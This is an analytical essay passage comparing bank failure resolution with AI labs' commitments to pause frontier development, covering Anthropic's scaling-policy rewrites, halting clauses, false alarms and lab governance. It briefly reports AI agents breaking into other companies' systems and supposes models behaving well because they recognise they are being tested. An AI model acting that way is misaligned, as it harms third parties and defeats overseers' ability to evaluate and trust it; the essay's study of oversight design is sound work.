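Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology companies and their investors. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling investments and needed new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by Friday morning they were asking for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank that day.

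Deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 per customer, which left about 94% of the bank's deposits uninsured. On Friday the FDIC said that uninsured customers would get part of their money the following week and wait for the rest. The government failed to find an acceptable buyer, and on Sunday evening it announced that all depositors would have access to all their money on Monday. It used a legal exception for cases that threaten the financial system, because it feared runs on other banks.

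The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, and it charged other banks a special levy for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. It did not protect shareholders or unsecured bondholders. The decision to protect uninsured depositors benefited customers who had accepted the risk of leaving millions in one account, and it gives large depositors elsewhere more reason to expect the same treatment.

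The bank had sent the FDIC its first resolution plan only in December 2022, three months before it failed, which left little time to review the plan, let alone test it. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a mature plan could have achieved, but it does show that some plans would have been too slow. The playbook described earlier, for a bank with $60 billion in liquid funds, has triggers when those funds fall to $50 billion and $35 billion. A run of $42 billion would have passed both in a day, perhaps before the directors had finished their first meeting.

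British officials also changed course that weekend. On Friday the Bank of England said it intended to put Silicon Valley Bank's UK subsidiary into an insolvency procedure. Technology companies warned they would not be able to pay their staff. By Monday morning the Bank of England had used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, without public money. The sale was improvised, but it relied on general powers that had been in place since the Banking Act 2009.

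### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse's failure, nine days after Silicon Valley Bank's, is the most direct test so far of resolution plans for a global bank. According to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, which advised the Swiss government, Credit Suisse was the first global systemically important bank to face imminent resolution. It had a resolution plan and met its capital and liquidity requirements. *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (Al Arabiya, 2023) reported that the bank had earned full marks for resolution planning a few months before it failed.

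Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 inspections at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 problems, 113 of which it classed as high-risk or critical. In summer 2022 it told the bank to prepare for a crisis, including by getting ready to sell parts of the business and later all of it. FINMA (2023) says it had also prepared a restructuring of the bank, which was ready to use in March 2023.

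On Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, the other large Swiss bank, would take over Credit Suisse instead. An emergency law let the merger go ahead without shareholder approval. The Swiss National Bank offered up to CHF 200 billion in additional loans, half of them with a government guarantee, and the government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's possible losses. UBS gave up the guarantees in August. Taxpayers lost nothing, but had carried the risk for five months.

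The losses also fell in an unusual order. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion, while FINMA had the bank write off billions of francs of Additional Tier 1 bonds, a risky kind of debt whose terms allow this in a crisis. The bank's ordinary loss-absorbing bonds kept their value and became debts of UBS.

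### Why the Swiss did not use the plan

FINMA said it favoured the Credit Suisse takeover because it would stabilise the situation fastest and carried less risk than restructuring. According to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want Switzerland to be the first country to try resolution on a global bank.

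We can reconstruct her reasoning with invented numbers. In the earlier example, a rescue costs the government 50 and a planned failure costs it 45, so the government lets the bank fail. But a planned failure costs 45 only if the plan works. Suppose a failed attempt would cost 150, and officials are 90% sure of success. The expected cost of using the plan is then 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 150 = 55.5, so they choose the rescue. They would have to be more than 95% sure to choose the plan, and it would be hard to be that sure of a plan nobody has tried on a bank of this size.

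A successful closure in one country would make officials everywhere more confident, but the first country to try it takes the risk, so each government would like another to go first. The first lab to carry out a shutdown plan would be in a similar position, with no earlier example to reassure its directors, staff or suppliers.

Whether a buyer was available also mattered. A merger that costs the government only 40 is the better choice even when officials are certain the plan would work. Switzerland has used up this option, since no other Swiss bank is large enough to take over UBS.

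### Inquiries, lawsuits and reforms

In its October 2023 review of the Credit Suisse case, the FSB concluded that Switzerland had preserved financial stability, but it raised questions about why the authorities had not chosen resolution. According to finews.asia's *FSB: Other Options Existed for Credit Suisse Takeover*, the FSB found that the existing international framework would have allowed resolution.

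The Swiss parliamentary committee's report *Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (December 2024) blamed the failure on years of mismanagement at the bank and criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements. The committee found that no misconduct by officials had caused the crisis, and it credited the authorities with preventing a global one. It thought a sale to a foreign bank might have been better for Switzerland's competitive position in the long run, but accepted that by March 2023 it was too late for one. It was harsher about the rules, which it said could not withstand a crisis of confidence.

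FINMA acknowledged in *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) that parts of Credit Suisse's recovery plan, which it had approved in 2022, did not work as intended. A recovery plan sets out how a bank would save itself before it needs resolution. FINMA now intends to check more carefully whether banks can carry out the measures in these plans. It also wants resolution plans to allow for faster runs and a wider range of crises, and it wants to hold regular exercises with the other authorities involved.

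Courts were still examining the weekend's decisions three and a half years later. The largest dispute is over the write-down of the bonds, which a Swiss court cancelled in October 2025. UBS might owe billions as a result, although *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) describes its liability as unclear. The case was still pending in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

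The Swiss state has won several other cases. In July 2026 a New York appeals court rejected an appeal by bondholders who had sued Switzerland there (Frank (2026), *CS-Übernahme*). The Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed a claim for damages against the state and upheld the use of emergency powers (Feller and Frey (2026), *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*). In October the same court ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled or cut the bonuses of the bank's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026)).

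If the Supreme Court also restores the write-down, officials in the next crisis will be fairly free to act as they see fit. Otherwise, they will know that a court may undo a hasty order years later. The FSB's standard was meant to avoid this uncertainty by limiting courts to awarding compensation.

The main Swiss reform, which the government proposed in June 2025, would require UBS to fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital at the parent bank, so that losses abroad would not weaken the parent. FINMA had found that the parent bank was the weakest part of the Credit Suisse group, partly because a 2013 rule obliged FINMA to relax the parent's capital requirements. FINMA has also asked for the power to fine banks and for rules that make senior managers personally responsible for their areas. These changes would make a failure less likely and easier to manage, but none would oblige a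 future finance minister to use the resolution plan.

### Abandoned plans or wider options

| Failure | What officials had prepared or announced | What they did | Who bore losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular, 2017 | A bail-in that kept the bank independent | Sold it overnight under resolution powers | Shareholders and junior bondholders |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Partial payment to uninsured depositors at first | Protected all depositors, then sold the business | Shareholders, bondholders and, through a levy, other banks |
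| Silicon Valley Bank UK, 2023 | An insolvency procedure | Sold it over a weekend under resolution powers | Its American parent |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | A restructuring with bail-in | Merged it with UBS under emergency law and offered public guarantees | Holders of one class of bonds and, in part, shareholders |

In each of these cases, the authorities did something other than the closure they had first prepared or announced. This supports Gould's prediction that the failure of one of the largest US banks would not follow its plan. Four cases are not many, but the reasons for the changes are likely to recur. Runs were faster than officials had assumed, and a buyer could calm depositors in a way a bail-in could not.

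Supporters of planning reply that preparation gave the authorities more options. Swissinfo quoted Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, as saying in the agency's annual report on five Swiss banks that the authorities had options in March 2023 "that simply did not exist ten years ago." He was defending his own agency's work, and the option the authorities chose relied on emergency law and public guarantees, much as it would have in 2008. The resolution plan may have strengthened the government's position in its talks with UBS, but only if UBS believed that the minister would use it.

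Popular and the British subsidiary are better evidence for Angehrn's view. In both cases officials changed their method at the last moment, which they could do because they already had the legal power to transfer a bank without its owners' consent. At Popular they also had bonds that could absorb losses. General tools like these have proved more useful than detailed scenarios.

The record on promises is less encouraging. Governments had promised that investors would bear the losses from a failing bank and that taxpayers would not be at risk. The EU kept this promise with Popular, but Switzerland put public money at risk for Credit Suisse even though the bank had a finished plan. Lenders who still expected a rescue after the reforms therefore had reason to. ANU notes that the study by Berndt and colleagues ended in 2022, before Credit Suisse failed, so the study cannot show whether lenders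 became more sceptical of a rescue afterwards.

A lab has less room to depart from its plan than a bank regulator does. When Swiss authorities set their plan aside, they still achieved their main aim of preventing a panic. A lab that set its plan aside would probably carry on training, which the plan exists to prevent. All four banks also ended up with a buyer, and a sale would defeat the purpose of a lab's shutdown.

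Credit Suisse also shows that a plan achieves little if the people in charge do not want to use it. FINMA had legal powers, a completed restructuring plan and months of warning, but the authorities still preferred an alternative that seemed safer that weekend. A lab's directors would have easier alternatives too, such as ordering another round of tests or waiting to see what a competitor does. They are more likely to resist these if they decided before the crisis which findings would require them to stop.

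## Writing the conditions that oblige a lab to stop

Most leading labs have already published some account of the findings that would make them stop. Anthropic was first, in September 2023, with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes how the company tests new models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that eleven other companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

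A halting clause must specify what the lab measures, how sure it must be of the result, what work stops and for how long, what allows a restart, and who may change the clause. If a lab leaves any of these vague, it can often use that vagueness to avoid the other requirements.

### What the labs have promised

Most labs measure capabilities, meaning what a model can do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that two-thirds of the companies they studied described their thresholds only in vague terms, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon. OpenAI had one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that improves AI. A model would cross it by producing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind had thresholds in four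 areas, including cyberattacks and AI research. But it called its thresholds for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) exploratory, and did not say how much of that risk it would accept.

A lab could also promise to stop if its safeguards fail too often, for example if more than 1% of attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help succeed. No company had set such a figure. Or the lab could promise to stop after a certain kind of event, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents also got into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody needs to interpret a test score to know that such an event has happened, but by then some harm has been done. A lab therefore needs test results to give early warning and named events to catch what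 the tests miss.

The standard of proof may matter more than the threshold. A lab can promise to stop when it has evidence that a model is dangerous, or when it can no longer show that the model is safe, and the second can happen long before the first. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models would give little help to someone making biological weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Throughout those months, a lab would have had to stop if it had promised to do so without proof of safety, but not if it had promised to do so only on proof of danger.

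Stelling and colleagues at the safety organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Four companies shared the best score on that criterion, 50%.

| Company | What it said it would do, as of December 2025 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
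| OpenAI | Halt further development at its highest capability thresholds | Says nothing about withdrawing released models |
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models, and withdraw models as a last resort | Weaker wording on decisions about release |
| Meta | Stop development if its safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the threat |
| xAI | Possibly shut down the system for a time | Says only that it "may" do so, if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

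The other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 25% or less. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so labs could improve a good deal by borrowing one another's wording. The scores measure what companies wrote and depend partly on the scorers' judgement, so we can't infer from them whether xAI would be slower to stop than OpenAI. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the company replaced its policy two months later.

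### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes this passage, which appeared in bold on the policy's second page. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and each new level of capability required a stricter set. Under a narrow exception for competition, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

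The second version, in October 2024, widened this escape clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to admit the danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic also replaced its fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, and extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It acknowledged that its latest tests had finished three days late.

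In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first needed its third safety level, it amended its policy so that this level no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats at this level did not depend on theft. That may be right, but outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a lab lowers a requirement just as it takes effect.

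The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy, effective the same day, which dropped both this threshold and the pledge to pause.

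Anthropic amended the new policy four times by July. Some changes added outside scrutiny, such as one in April that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews. Others dealt with the threshold for automated research, which the company admits has been hard to define. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in the same time.

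The July amendment settled how the threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to a third of its old pace without AI's help, and AI triples it. The overall pace is unchanged, so the threshold has not been crossed, even though AI accounts for two-thirds of the progress. Anthropic reasons that the danger comes from runaway acceleration, which has not begun in this case. But the lab could depend on AI for most of its research before the condition applied.

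Appendix A of the policy now contains the closest thing to a duty to stop. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Whether it has promised to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
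| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, have contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| At least one is close and has weak safeguards | No |
| Too little evidence to tell | No |

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. But the two cases in which it makes no promise are the most likely when several labs are close together and keep their safeguards partly secret. If a model helped people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to keep certain protections in place, but that alone would not trigger a promised delay. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not provide even those protections.

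The restart condition in the first row is also unusual because it can be met even if no one has made the model safer. If the nearest rival is five months behind and keeps working, Anthropic's duty to delay ends when the rival catches up, after at most about five months.

### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. It argues that total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one careful lab paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged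 that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different main reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that the old pledge was distorting the company's judgement of risk. Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could force a unilateral pause and badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

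Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was defending his own project, but this part of his account is credible because it does not flatter his employer. It is also what the theory of commitment predicts when the people who would suffer from a stop are the ones who judge the evidence. The pledge seems to have been strong enough to put pressure on the people judging the test results, but not strong enough to make the lab stop if the results called for it. A lab can respond by weakening the pledge, as Anthropic did, or by having someone else judge the results.

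Critics mainly object that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can freely amend it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic employees told Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When another critic said it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that he had only meant that the conditions were clear, and had not said that they would never change. Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, since people relied on it when deciding whether to support the company.

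Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to admit the change early than to break the promise when it mattered, but he thought that, as a result, nobody should put much weight on the company's next commitment.

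Karnofsky answered that he did not think "we can revise anytime" described the policy accurately, because the change took a year of hard work after he began pushing for it in February 2025. He wants revisions to be somewhat difficult, but less difficult than this one was. He also argued that binding promises can go wrong in a field that changes so quickly, because a lab may end up working on a measure that no longer helps. He thinks public goals still motivate a lab that has not promised to stop if it misses them, since missing them embarrasses the company and its managers.

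The year of work is evidence of friction, but the friction was informal. It came from the need to persuade colleagues, which outsiders could neither see nor count on to last. The four later amendments came at intervals of four to six weeks. Under the written rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

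Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to favour it on balance. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They thought the last was the most honest, and they had never thought a pause likely. But they pointed out that the company used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They suggested less demanding promises that it could still have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

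### Whether the trigger should depend on rivals

An unconditional trigger is easier to check because outsiders need to know only what the lab found and whether it stopped. Managers cannot use a competitor as an excuse, and the stop sends a clearer warning. Karnofsky doubts the value of that warning. He thinks a lab that paused alone in the political climate of early 2026 would have looked deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, and has described them in a private document, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them well enough for a binding promise. A private list can guide a lab's leaders, but outsiders cannot hold them to it.

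A trigger that depends on what rivals do keeps a lab from stopping pointlessly, but it can leave labs waiting for each other. Suppose two labs each promise to delay once there is strong evidence that the other has contained the risk. If neither has, neither has to delay, even if both would prefer that both did. They can avoid this by making each promise depend on what the other lab has signed. Each lab's promise to stop at a given threshold would start on the day the other is bound by the same clause, so both would take effect together.

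The number of rivals that must sign also affects whether the promise takes effect. Suppose a lab has five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of signing. There is only a 33% chance that all five sign, but a 74% chance that at least four do. If the lab insists on unanimity, its promise will probably never take effect. If it accepts four out of five, it risks the fifth carrying on, which is tolerable if that rival is far behind but very dangerous if it leads.

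A lab's default obligation matters most when evidence is scarce. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it can carry on if it knows little about them. A lab could reverse this by promising to delay unless it has strong evidence that a rival is about to pass the same threshold without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky opposes such defaults because labs know little about one another's unreleased models, and a company might be stuck in a costly pause that nobody thought useful.

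A lab can avoid much of this dispute by treating short and long stops differently. A lab that pauses for a few weeks but continues its research loses little ground to its rivals, as the estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggested. It can therefore promise a short pause whatever its rivals do, and consider their behaviour only when deciding whether to extend it.

### Attempts to stop together

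The idea that labs should stop together predates the current worry about automated research. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that labs pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a lab should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous" than to agree that labs should pause.

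In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", lab employees asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, not for an immediate pause. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (text given in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter had 1,224 signatures within a day, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed.

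In early September the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety called on the labs to work together without waiting for Washington. Their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development within nine hours that day. This was a striking change for companies that rarely agree, but an endorsement is easy to give, and none of them had yet bound itself to a shared trigger.

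*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Amodei set out in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside labs with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei's speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike a danger threshold, this rule doesn't require anyone to prove that the model is harmful, because the wait applies to every large advance. But someone would still have to define "much stronger", and a lab could try to avoid the rule by advancing in many small steps.

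Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. A slowdown that held every lab in its current position would suit the leader. Karnofsky, however, thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. Both can be right, since a leader's offer is more believable than a loser's, but the leader should not write the terms.

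In February, Karnofsky also doubted that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back. He thought some companies just behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. The September endorsements are some evidence against him, though only from the largest labs. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. Legislation would remove that risk and would also bind companies unwilling to sign.

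### False alarms

Any test for danger makes mistakes, and when few models are dangerous, many of the alarms from even a good test are false. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so half of its alarms would be false. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the same test would flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false.

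In the first case, therefore, a lab that closed at every alarm would be responding to a false alarm half the time. Its managers would know this, and would have a defensible reason to ignore any particular alarm. If the lab pauses and tests again, it can separate many of the false alarms from the real ones. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each further test is as accurate as the first and that the tests' errors are independent.

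| What the lab does after an alarm | Safe models it abandons, out of 90 | Dangerous models it clears, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Closes at once | 90 | 0 |
| Pauses, and resumes if one further test finds no danger | 9 | 9 |
| Pauses, and resumes only if two further tests both find no danger | About 17 | About 1 |

Under the stricter review, the lab abandons a few more safe models than it does with the single retest, but it clears far fewer dangerous ones. That trade-off is usually worthwhile when a mistake could be catastrophic, which is a reason to make restarting harder than pausing. Under all three rules, the lab also misses the 10 dangerous models that never set off an alarm.

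Assuming that the tests are independent is optimistic. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, it may pass every test of the same kind, and repeating one test three times would then add little. Reviewers need different methods, such as examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and preferably different people to apply them.

The first pause should be automatic. As Karnofsky described, everyone who interprets the test is under pressure to explain the result away if an alarm leads to closure. They have much less to lose by answering honestly if it leads to a month's pause. An automatic rule also spares managers from deciding, on the day of the alarm, whether it is real. They would probably have no way of knowing, and would have strong reasons to guess that it was false.

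### A sample clause

The following invented clause combines these choices. The time periods are illustrative, and a real lab would have to base them on how long it takes to train and test a model.

1. **Trigger.** The company will pause if a listed test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, if its testers cannot rule this out within 30 days of starting, or if a model gains unauthorised access to anyone else's systems.
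2. **Pause.** Within 24 hours the company will stop training that model and any more capable one, and will stop using that model in its own research. The pause lasts 30 days and needs nobody's approval.
3. **Restart.** Two outside teams, using different methods, will assess the model separately. Work may resume after the 30 days only if both conclude in writing that the model is safe or the danger is contained.
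4. **Extension.** If they do not, the pause continues. After 180 days the company will begin to wind down its frontier work, unless both teams confirm that a rival has crossed the same threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. The board may then vote to resume, but must publish its reasons 30 days beforehand and state that it considers the model dangerous.
5. **Amendment.** A change that weakens this clause takes effect 180 days after publication. It does not apply to a pause already under way or to any model whose training began before it took effect. A change that strengthens the clause takes effect at once. The outside teams decide which kind a change is, and these rules also cover changes to this paragraph.

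| Part | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Failure to rule out danger counts as a trigger | Years of work in the grey area between proof of safety and proof of danger |
| Unauthorised access counts as a trigger | Arguments about test scores after a model has already caused harm |
| No approval needed for the first pause | Managers explaining the alarm away |
| Limit on internal use | A lab holding back a model from customers while using it to build the next one |
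| Two separate teams | One mistaken or captured reviewer restarting the work |
| Rivals count only after 180 days | A competitor's behaviour becoming an excuse on the first day |
| Published admission of danger | A quiet return to work |
| Notice, and no effect on models already in training | The company rewriting the rule when a particular model is about to break it |

If Anthropic had been required to give 180 days' notice, its 24 February 2026 rewrite of its pledge would have taken effect on 23 August, a month after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. Anthropic's staff, customers and critics would have had six months to object, and the old pledge would have covered every model whose training began in that time.

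A notice period also delays good changes. If a required test turned out to be useless, the lab would have to spend six months pausing for its false alarms before it could drop the test, though it could add a better one at once because that would strengthen the clause. Karnofsky's warning about rigid promises applies here, and a lab that expects its tests to become outdated quickly might choose 90 days. The period should not be shorter than the time needed to finish training a model after noticing that it may cross a threshold, or the notice will come too late to protect anyone.

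A company can still break a well-written clause. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A board that controls the text can also repeal the amendment rule and the rest of the text, unless someone outside the board has the legal power to block the repeal.

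## Giving someone the power to stop the lab and protecting the decision

Conditions for stopping are of little use unless somebody has the power to act on them and can withstand objections. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that different people hold the powers to build a model, check it and stop it. At most labs, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish what they find, but they can't stop anything. The order to stop therefore has to come from inside the company, and company law largely determines who can give it.

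A pause is usually an ordinary management decision. A chief executive who can start a training run can also cancel it, and shareholders have no vote. Closing the company is much harder. Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. To dissolve one, the directors must vote for it, and then holders of a majority of the voting shares must agree. Selling all or substantially all of the company's assets requires the same two votes. A board could probably end frontier training for good without asking shareholders, as long as it did neither.

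### Who could give the order today

Anthropic's chief executive can pause training. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions that depend on the company's risk assessments, so the officer can delay a model by withholding approval. But the officer is an employee, and the board can change the policy.

The board can overrule both of them. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), shareholders elect three of the seven directors in a general vote, in which the founders hold a majority, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The founders can therefore choose three directors by themselves, but the Trust's four can outvote those three.

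The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus, although the Trust had recently added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which matters if trustees have to decide whether a technical warning justifies stopping the company.

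Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. It can do so most clearly through the directors it elects and can remove. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This notice would give the trustees time to act through the board.

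In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They therefore have more freedom to stop the lab than Anthropic's directors, who must balance their company's mission against shareholders' financial interests.

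The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can make the company hold back a model even if it meets OpenAI's own standards for release. It is less clear whether the committee could halt training. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board. When the new structure took effect, every other director of the Foundation, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Almost everyone with the power to dismiss the company's directors was therefore one of those directors. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and new shareholders would add to the pressure on this arrangement.

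In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values, and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter does not name anyone to decide when that has happened.

Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can pause its work unless his superiors at Google and Alphabet overrule him. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet could close the unit without a shareholder vote, because Alphabet itself would continue. Google DeepMind is therefore legally the easiest of the three to shut down, but nobody there has a specific duty to consider doing so.

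| Body | What it can stop by itself | Who can replace its members |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Training or release, until the board objects | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Training, release or all frontier work | The Trust for four seats, and in practice the founders for three |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Little directly, but it can change the board's majority | The other trustees |
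| OpenAI's board | Training, release or all frontier work | The OpenAI Foundation |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Release of a model | The Foundation's board |
| Alphabet's board | Any of Google DeepMind's work, or the whole unit | Shareholders, among whom Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes |

### What directors may put before profit

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors are supposed to serve the shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, who had defended their anti-takeover measures as a way to protect the site's community rather than its owners' wealth. But courts rarely second-guess business decisions that have a plausible commercial reason. Alphabet's directors could defend a halt by pointing to the lawsuits, regulation and loss of reputation that a disaster would bring. They would face more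 legal risk if they ordered a halt while admitting that it was bad for shareholders in the long run.

Directors of a public benefit corporation can admit that, because they may pursue the company's mission alongside profit (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Under the Delaware statute, directors meet their duty to balance these aims if they are well informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. This standard is easy to meet, so it protects a board that halts training but also one that sees the same evidence and continues.

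The legal form matters more when somebody tries to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit charter is meant to leave directors free to refuse such an offer.

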